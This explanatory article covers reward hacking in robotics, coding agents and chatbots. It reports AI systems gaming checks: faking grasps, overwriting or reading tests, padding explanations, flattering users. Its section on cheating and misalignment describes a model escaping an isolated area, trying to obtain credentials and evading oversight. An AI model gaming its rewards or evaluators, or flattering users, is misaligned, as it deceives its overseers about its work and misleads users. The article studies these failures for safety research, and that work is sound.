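Unlike CoastRunners, a robot arm has no built-in score, so its designers have to decide what to measure and how. Control engineers traditionally grade the whole movement, while researchers who train robots by reinforcement learning often record only whether the task was done.

### Grading the movement or the result

A controller is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Tracking error measures how far the arm is from where it should be at each moment. Settling time is how long the arm takes to get within a set distance of its target and stay there. A quadratic cost adds up error and effort:

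cost = Σₖ (*e*ₖ² + *r* *u*ₖ²)

Here *e*ₖ is the distance from the target at step *k*, *u*ₖ is how far the controller moves the arm in that step, and *r* sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

Suppose a gripper starts 10 cm from its target. A gentle controller covers half the remaining distance at each step, and a brisk one covers 90%.

| Criterion | Gentle | Brisk |
|---|---|---|
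| Total squared error | 133 | 101 |
| Quadratic cost with *r* = 1 | 167 | 183 |
| Steps to settle within 5 mm | 5 | 2 |
| Within 5 mm after 4 steps? | no | yes |
| Within 5 mm after 5 steps? | yes | yes |

The gentle controller has the lower quadratic cost whenever *r* is above two thirds, but the brisk one settles sooner. A success rate is the share of attempts that pass a yes-or-no test like those in the last two rows. With a limit of four steps, the gentle controller's success rate is 0% and the brisk one's is 100%. With a limit of five steps, their success rates are equal. The brisk controller still jerks the arm 9 cm in its first move, which matters if the gripper is holding a full glass.

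Many simulated tasks can be scored by either error or success. In the Farama Foundation's FetchPush, an arm pushes a block towards a goal. The reward is either minus the block's distance from the goal or the result of a yes-or-no check that the block is within 5 cm of it.

Yes-or-no rewards are attractive because graded ones are hard to write. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* lists what a graded reward for stacking blocks would have to cover, including whether the arm is near the block, whether it approaches at the right angle and whether the block has left the ground. *Hindsight Experience Replay* introduced a way to learn from yes-or-no rewards alone. The method treats the place where the object ended up as the goal, so the arm can learn even from a failed push. Designers still have to write a test for whether the task is done, and that test can measure something that only approximates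 the task.

### A flipped brick, a faked grasp and a slammed table

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so the researchers added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and grasping it. The brick counted as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, since it could only get that high in the gripper. But one version of the reward measured the height of the brick's underside, so the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over, which raised the underside, without grasping it.

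Popov and colleagues attribute this to the wrong reference point on the brick. Using a point whose height hardly changes when the brick turns over, such as its centre, would close the loophole. Krakovna and colleagues add that a full test for stacking would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

In some runs, the partial rewards also led the arm to hold on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. When the researchers started attempts at various points along successful runs, the arm learned to stack from the yes-or-no reward alone. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

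In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the written test with human judgement. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a model learned a reward from their choices. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges saw the scene from only one angle and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

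The evidence for the table case is an anecdote retold in O'Reilly's *Hindsight experience replay*. Someone was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, but nothing held the table in place, and the arm learned to slam the table hard. Moving the table also moved the target, so the arm could change the measured distance without reaching properly. Defining the target relative to the room would fix this reaching task, but in a pushing task, an arm might then shift the table to carry a block to its target. Anchoring the table would prevent both exploits.

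### Models that judge from video

A simulator tracks the exact position of every object, but a real robot may need extra equipment just to locate two bricks. Researchers therefore increasingly give a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model, which takes images and text, and ask whether the robot carried out the instruction. They use the answer as a reward, to choose recordings for further training, or to decide whether the robot should try again.

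These judgements can be badly wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it, and 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot successfully pulled a drawer open.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, so guessing scores 0.50. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Detectors did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, and much worse when the outcome depended on physical contact. On assembly tasks with small, closely fitting parts, none scored above 0.60.

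All five detectors built specially for robot failures scored below the general models they were made from, though two of the gaps were tiny. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but always answering "failure" would have scored 79.7% on that test, because that share of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it answered "failure" for all 30 failures and for 28 of the 30 successes.

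Other detectors accept too many failed attempts. Of 30 recordings of failed household tasks, RoboReward-8B accepted all 30, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 in one run and 13 in another with different settings. Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it, the best open-weight model in the test, wrote before its answers. The reasoning often raised a doubt, but the model answered "success" anyway. When a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but never answered it. In another case, the model answered "success" after receiving three camera views of some grapes, which looked held in one view but were plainly still on the table in the other two. Extra cameras would have exposed the faked grasp to a careful human judge, but they don't help if the model fails to compare the views.

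Two simple changes help a little. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 2.3 points, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, and reports that this accepts far fewer failures than a plain yes-or-no question does. A higher threshold can't remove failures for which the model gives "yes" a very high probability.

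### What happens when a robot trains against the detector

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the rewards, most of the policies that failed had found ways to raise the predicted progress without solving the task. When the paper's own model, built to provide rewards, supplied them instead, failures more often came from rewards too flat or noisy to learn from.

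Real success can also rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an arm in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. Some runs took their reward from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames. Others used the simulator's record of whether the drawer was open. The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real arm without further training, for 120 trials per type of reward.

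| Reward during training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the real arm | Wrong drawer on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In a "wrong drawer" failure, the arm opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Anyone watching only the success rate would have thought the training was going well. In simulation, RoboReward-8B also raised both, success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

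Robometer's developers recommend ending an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, that test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of the real successes.

### Why ordinary accuracy did not reveal the fault

Robometer had looked reliable on the starting policy's attempts. Its AUC for telling successes from failures was 0.850. Against wrong-drawer failures alone the AUC was 0.539, barely better than guessing. These made up only about 17% of all failures, and in most of the rest the arm had made little progress, so they were easy to reject. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

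0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Pooling the two hospitals' X-rays hid a weakness in the same way, by filling the test with easy comparisons.

Suppose training maximises the detector's score minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best policy then multiplies each attempt's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts.

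Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. The average over all attempts was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. The table shows the results for β = 0.5 if every attempt gets the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
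| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because they mostly replace attempts that score far lower. If failures get the highest scores, stronger optimisation can lower the success rate. This happened in another version of the experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that shaped its movements. It settled on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell in both runs.

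The calculation covers only attempts the starting policy already makes. Training can also produce new attempts, such as a hand hovering in front of the camera. A detector's accuracy on ordinary recordings is little evidence of how it will score these.

### Checking and repairing the reward

Luo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a check that designers can run before training. The designers record the starting policy's attempts, label the outcomes and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, whereas one training run takes 5,040, so people could label the recordings by hand. The check was correct in all nine studies where the researchers tried it, and they made seven of the predictions in advance.

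One prediction concerned an arm that had to stack a bright red cube and not the similar decoy beside it. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. In one arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks a higher score than target stacks (0.67 against 0.55), and training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the check predicted no increase, and decoy stacks disappeared.

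The researchers' fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, render the frames again and score the new images with Robometer, so an opened upper drawer appears untouched. Policies trained on this reward ended with 31.3% success and 16.0% wrong-drawer failures in simulation, almost the same as with the simulator's record. On the real arm, 10.8% of these policies' attempts were wrong-drawer failures. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained.

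A simpler rule, which gives no reward whenever an object not named in the task moves, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. Re-rendering requires training in a simulator, and it removes only the reward that comes from moving other objects. It would not change the score of a hand that hovers in front of the camera without moving other objects.

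## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

A computer can check a program by running it, so developers who train language models to write software reward the models for writing programs that pass a suite of tests. Each test runs the program on some input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers can use the same reward to train coding agents, which are language models that open files, run commands and edit code over many steps.

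### Why laboratories chose tests

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and returns the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For mathematics it compares the final answer with an answer key, and for code it runs the tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checks. They trace the method's name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1.

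Before that, developers mostly took the reward from a learned judge, a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. A test suite takes little compute to run and needs no human ratings. Researchers also widely assumed it would be hard to game, since a persuasive explanation does not make a broken program run. One paper in the review called exact matching against an answer key unhackable.

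Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that passing tests is only a proxy for working code. Users may give a program any input, but a test suite covers only a few.

### Wrong programs that pass and right ones that fail

Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the median of a list of numbers. The three tests use the lists [1, 2, 3], [5] and [7, 9, 12], and the correct answers are 2, 5 and 9. A program that returns the middle number without sorting the list passes all three tests. But the program is wrong, because it returns 1 for [3, 1, 2], whose median is 2.

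Adding a test that expects 1 as the median of the list 1, 2 would make the suite reject a correct program that returns the usual answer, 1.5. The task did not specify how to handle a list with an even number of entries.

Gupta and Joshi collect evidence of both faults. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. On a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks, and it needed only one attempt on 18.4% of them.

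Tests added to catch wrong programs can also reject correct ones. In the same audit, language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of the time those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Answer checkers for mathematics also tend to reject too many answers. One study found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of these used a language, format or notation that the checker did not recognise.

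### Why the two faults affect training differently

Let a suite accept a share *a* of wrong programs and reject a share *b* of right ones, at random. A right program then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so being right is worth

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

If the test suite accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of right ones, the average reward is 0.2 for wrong programs and 0.9 for right ones, and the difference, *J*, is 0.7. In theory, training improves the model more slowly as *J* shrinks, stops improving it when *J* is zero, and makes it worse when *J* is negative.

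Models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. It scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula does not predict.

False acceptances do more harm than false rejections, although the formula weights them equally. In one coding experiment with *J* held at 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

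The difference is larger when a suite makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task, of which two are right, two are subtly wrong and four are broken. Group relative policy optimization gives them these advantages:

| Test suite | Right programs | Subtly wrong programs | Broken programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accepts the subtly wrong programs | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
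| Rejects one of the right programs | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

If the test suite rejects one of the two correct programs, training still strongly reinforces the other. If it rejects both, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If it accepts an incorrect program, the model becomes more likely to repeat that mistake and be rewarded for it again.

How far a model exploits a checker's mistake depends on whether it can find the mistake and trigger it repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted wrong answers that had a certain feature. When the feature was a particular keyword, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When it was a particular opening phrase, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the feature worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The drop in accuracy depended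 on how much the feature raised the reward, multiplied by how often the model used it before training.

False rejections can teach odd habits too. When a checker rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

### Training on a suite with natural leaks

In many of these experiments, researchers inserted the errors on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors already present in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems that people train on, with about three tests per problem. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests to each problem.

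Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, on 250 of the problems. Half the runs used the original tests for reward and half used the extra ones. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds for each suite and 400 training steps per run. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 percentage points.

Both sets of models then attempted 292 new problems, graded with the extra tests. Models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 on the difference. Both sets scored higher than the untrained model. But during training, the models graded with the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have wrongly concluded that they were better.

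Throughout training, about 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and found that about 48% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the problem did not allow. An earlier version of the audit rules put the share of wrong programs at 69%, so even a suite of 105 tests is an unreliable standard of correctness.

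Rewarding wrong programs did little damage because training did not make them more common. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. On the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong differed from one another. A mistake that passes three tests on one problem rarely helps on the next, so there was probably no general trick for training to reinforce.

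Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, though only one of the comparisons was sensitive enough to be convincing. Larger models working on longer tasks may find tricks that carry over from one task to another.

The experiment also produced a check that takes little compute and predicts on which problems wrong programs will earn rewards. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This predicted the outcome well (rank correlation 0.80). On the problems it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of these cases, although some of the repairs would have to be made to the extra tests.

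### Faulty verifiers compared with an exact reward

Zhang had to audit programs using hand-checked rules because neither suite was reliable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task outside coding whose true score a computer can calculate exactly. A model has to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision.

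The exact reward compares those sets with the features that the model cites. Precision *P* is the share of the cited features that matter, and recall *R* is the share of a sufficient set that the model cites. Apart from penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision,

score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

If three features determine the decision and the model cites exactly those three, the score is 1. If it cites those three and five others, precision falls to 3/8 and the score falls to 0.55.

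The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this reward, then trained copies of the same model on verifiers with known faults. Before training, they measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Pairs ranked wrongly | True score after training |
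|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Works from a policy with one rule missing | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 13% | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.714 |

Two of the verifiers, those for sufficiency and recall, do not penalize irrelevant features, and models trained on them padded their explanations. With the sufficiency verifier, the average number of cited features rose from between five and six to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in the other. The training reward approached its maximum while the true score fell.

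The verifier that checks only the decision failed in a different way, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. All the answers in a group therefore earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The verifier with a missing rule often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and it did no measurable harm. A language model used as a judge also did well, with a true score of 0.865, though it was tested in only one run.

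Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it overrates explanations on average and pessimistic if it underrates them. In their main experiment, the loss of true score compared with exact training roughly followed

loss ≈ β × *s* × *u*

where *s* is the share of pairs that the verifier ranks wrongly and *u* is the share of training steps that carry any learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking did 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier was too generous. An optimistic verifier gives the model something to pursue, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes good answers.

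The direction of this result is better supported than its size. On a second software implementation, training on the sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven. But the drops were between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. The ratio between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers in this second implementation was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

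An exact score can also be misleading on new material. When the models explained decisions under real policies, the padding model got the highest overall score, 0.779, because citing nearly every feature happened to score well on those policies. Only its low precision showed that it was padding.

### When the agent can reach the tests

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest mistakes. An agent with access to files may be able to pass the tests more directly, by reading the tests or a stored solution, altering the tests, or writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

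Some models cheat in these ways when training rewards it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which eight models could overwrite the tests, and two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In another part of the experiment, six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two began cheating within 100 training steps, and their real performance collapsed. In a separate study, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator cheated 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems.

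The opportunity to cheat is not always enough for a model to learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat on them very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers suspect that these models do not readily generalize cheating from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it more easily after training on examples.

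Closing the loopholes in tests reduces gaming. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, stronger graders cut agents' rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering their rate of task success. Such fixes take work for each environment, and researchers have mostly tested them on agents that were already trained rather than during training.

Developers can also look for cheating afterwards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files as ways to detect it. The judge was very effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little.

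Agents can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face while attempting a hacking challenge in pre-release testing, according to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026).

### What else a model learns from cheating

Zhang cites a study published by Anthropic in November 2025 as evidence that a model which learns to hack its rewards can become broadly misaligned, behaving against its developers' wishes well beyond the original tasks. According to Zhang, this effect depended on the exploits counting as cheating, which using the accidental leaks in MBPP does not. The wording of the training prompt could therefore matter, because an exploit that the prompt permits no longer counts as cheating, even though it earns the same reward.

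In August 2026, Anthropic trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes that gave undeserved rewards. Exame (2026) reports that the model learned to exploit the loopholes. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain login credentials. Anthropic had built the environments to study this kind of behaviour, so the result shows that such training can have these effects but doesn't measure how often ordinary training does.

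*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used fine-tuning on examples, instead of reinforcement learning, to train models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When models were trained only on tasks without oversight, their rate of cheating on tasks where they had to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the cheating transfer.

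Models also learn unwanted behavior outside such experiments. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheatBench* that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents began addressing reviewers who were never mentioned in their instructions. The agents had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

### How the treatment of cheating changes measured ability

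METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

A hypothetical example shows how the choice matters. A model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It completes 40 honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails the other 30.

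| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | under 40 hours |
| Left out of the count | 57% | over 40 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | over 40 hours |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to hand the model real work, because the work did not get done as intended. But this can understate what the model could do if the shortcuts were removed, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheated attempts overstates the model's ability if they come mostly from hard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) found that agents tended to cheat more on harder tasks, so excluding those attempts would make the remaining set too easy.

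### Why measured cheating rates differ so much

CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, tests agents in ten categories, including mathematics, software, creative writing and board games. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, then includes a clue that leads to a way of cheating. In the software category, an agent has to fix a bug in a project whose history contains the reference fix, and deliberately looking for that fix counts as cheating. Failed attempts to cheat also count, but merely coming across a clue does not.

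The overall score is the unweighted average of the ten categories. One of them, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinions or interests, and does not count acts of cheating.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. According to Gray Swan (2026), its reward-hacking benchmark measures how models exploit weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria to get good results without completing the task. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, although it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates for individual models over 25 scenarios.

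| Model in CheatBench | CheatBench, overall | CheatBench, software only | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | 4.1% (Fable 5.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 50.9% |

Of the three models tested in the same version both times, Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate in each test, while Gemini and Grok swap second and third place. The rates for Fable and Astra differ much more between the tests, which could reflect improvements in the newer versions or differences between the tests. Gray Swan announced rates of 0.7% to 9.5% for a group of models that includes one it calls "GPT6-Astra", which may or may not be the version that scored 47% on CheatBench. The tracker's results also call for caution because it has so few scenarios that a handful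 can dominate the result. A single failure in 25 would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores.

CheatBench's overall score is also a poor guide to how models behave on coding tasks. GPT-6 Sol scored 72% overall but never looked for the reference repair in the software category, whereas Kimi K3 scored 70% overall and looked for it on 53% of the software tasks. The software figure counts a task if any recorded attempt cheated, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for other categories.

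Roth and colleagues tested four models on two older benchmarks and found that how often the models cheated depended heavily on the opportunity each benchmark offered. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the written task, so a program can pass only by treating the test cases specially. All four models did this on 78–100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, where agents can cheat on ordinary programming problems, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time.

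Their own benchmark takes the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal Bench and adds to each a folder containing the solution and the tests. A note in the folder explains what the files are for. Software records any access to the files, so no judge has to interpret what the agent did. Without a warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 44.9%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four models on this benchmark, but least often on ImpossibleBench.

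An automatic record avoids disputes about what an agent did, but people can still disagree about whether the agent was wrong to do it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The benchmark counts this as cheating, although the user could have made an informed choice. CheatBench is designed to avoid such doubtful cases by making the user's expectations clear and leaving out tasks that look impossible, since an agent might reasonably treat those as broken and try to repair them.

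Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect how often agents cheat. Cheating on one chess task fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability with other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess algorithms. On Terminal Bench, a general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate from 34.5% to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and was still 16.3% when the prompt told it not to read the folder.

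Even within one benchmark, a model may ignore one kind of opportunity to cheat and take another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted exploits in text-based games. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, but it exploited bugs in the games' code in 28% of its runs. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score in their own study means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

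## Chatbots trained on user approval

Developers can check a coding agent's program by running it, but they can't test a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with a friend that way. Instead, they ask people to choose the better of two pieces of advice. They collect many of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. One of the robots described earlier was trained on similar choices and learned to fake its grasp.

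### Turning choices into a reward

The second model, called a reward model, reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number *r*. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two answers' numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Training minimises log loss on the recorded choices, which works out as

loss = ln(1 + e^(−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))))

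This is the logistic loss from the X-ray classifiers, with the reward difference as the margin. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. It predicts that 73% of people prefer A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same losses.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a flexible reward model trained on it with enough data reproduces the raters' preferences, including their biases. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief to one that corrects it, the best-fitting reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher for the answer that agrees. An imperfect reward model also adds errors of its own. The chatbot's success is measured by the reward model's output, so the chatbot can raise its score by giving more of the kinds of answers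 that the model overrates.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The chatbot trains to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the trained chatbot gives. It is zero if training has changed nothing. As with the robot detectors, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β) and rescales. If the starting model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, the raters' 60–40 preference has these effects:

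| Penalty weight β | Agrees with a mistaken user after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm what a user believes rather than give accurate answers or sound judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training on a given prompt increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(*r*/β) is higher for the starting model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones. Here *r* is an answer's reward, and a larger β means weaker training. If training is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough.

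Weak training can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer nine in ten agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. But if rewards are measured in log-odds, the average reward difference is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so weak training would slightly favour correction.

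Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the rest.

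### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

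Separate tests can miss this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.12 higher. The candid answer still wins when any one or two of the new signals are added, but the flattering answer wins by 0.06 when all three are.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one measured much the same approval that the update was trained on. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

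Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

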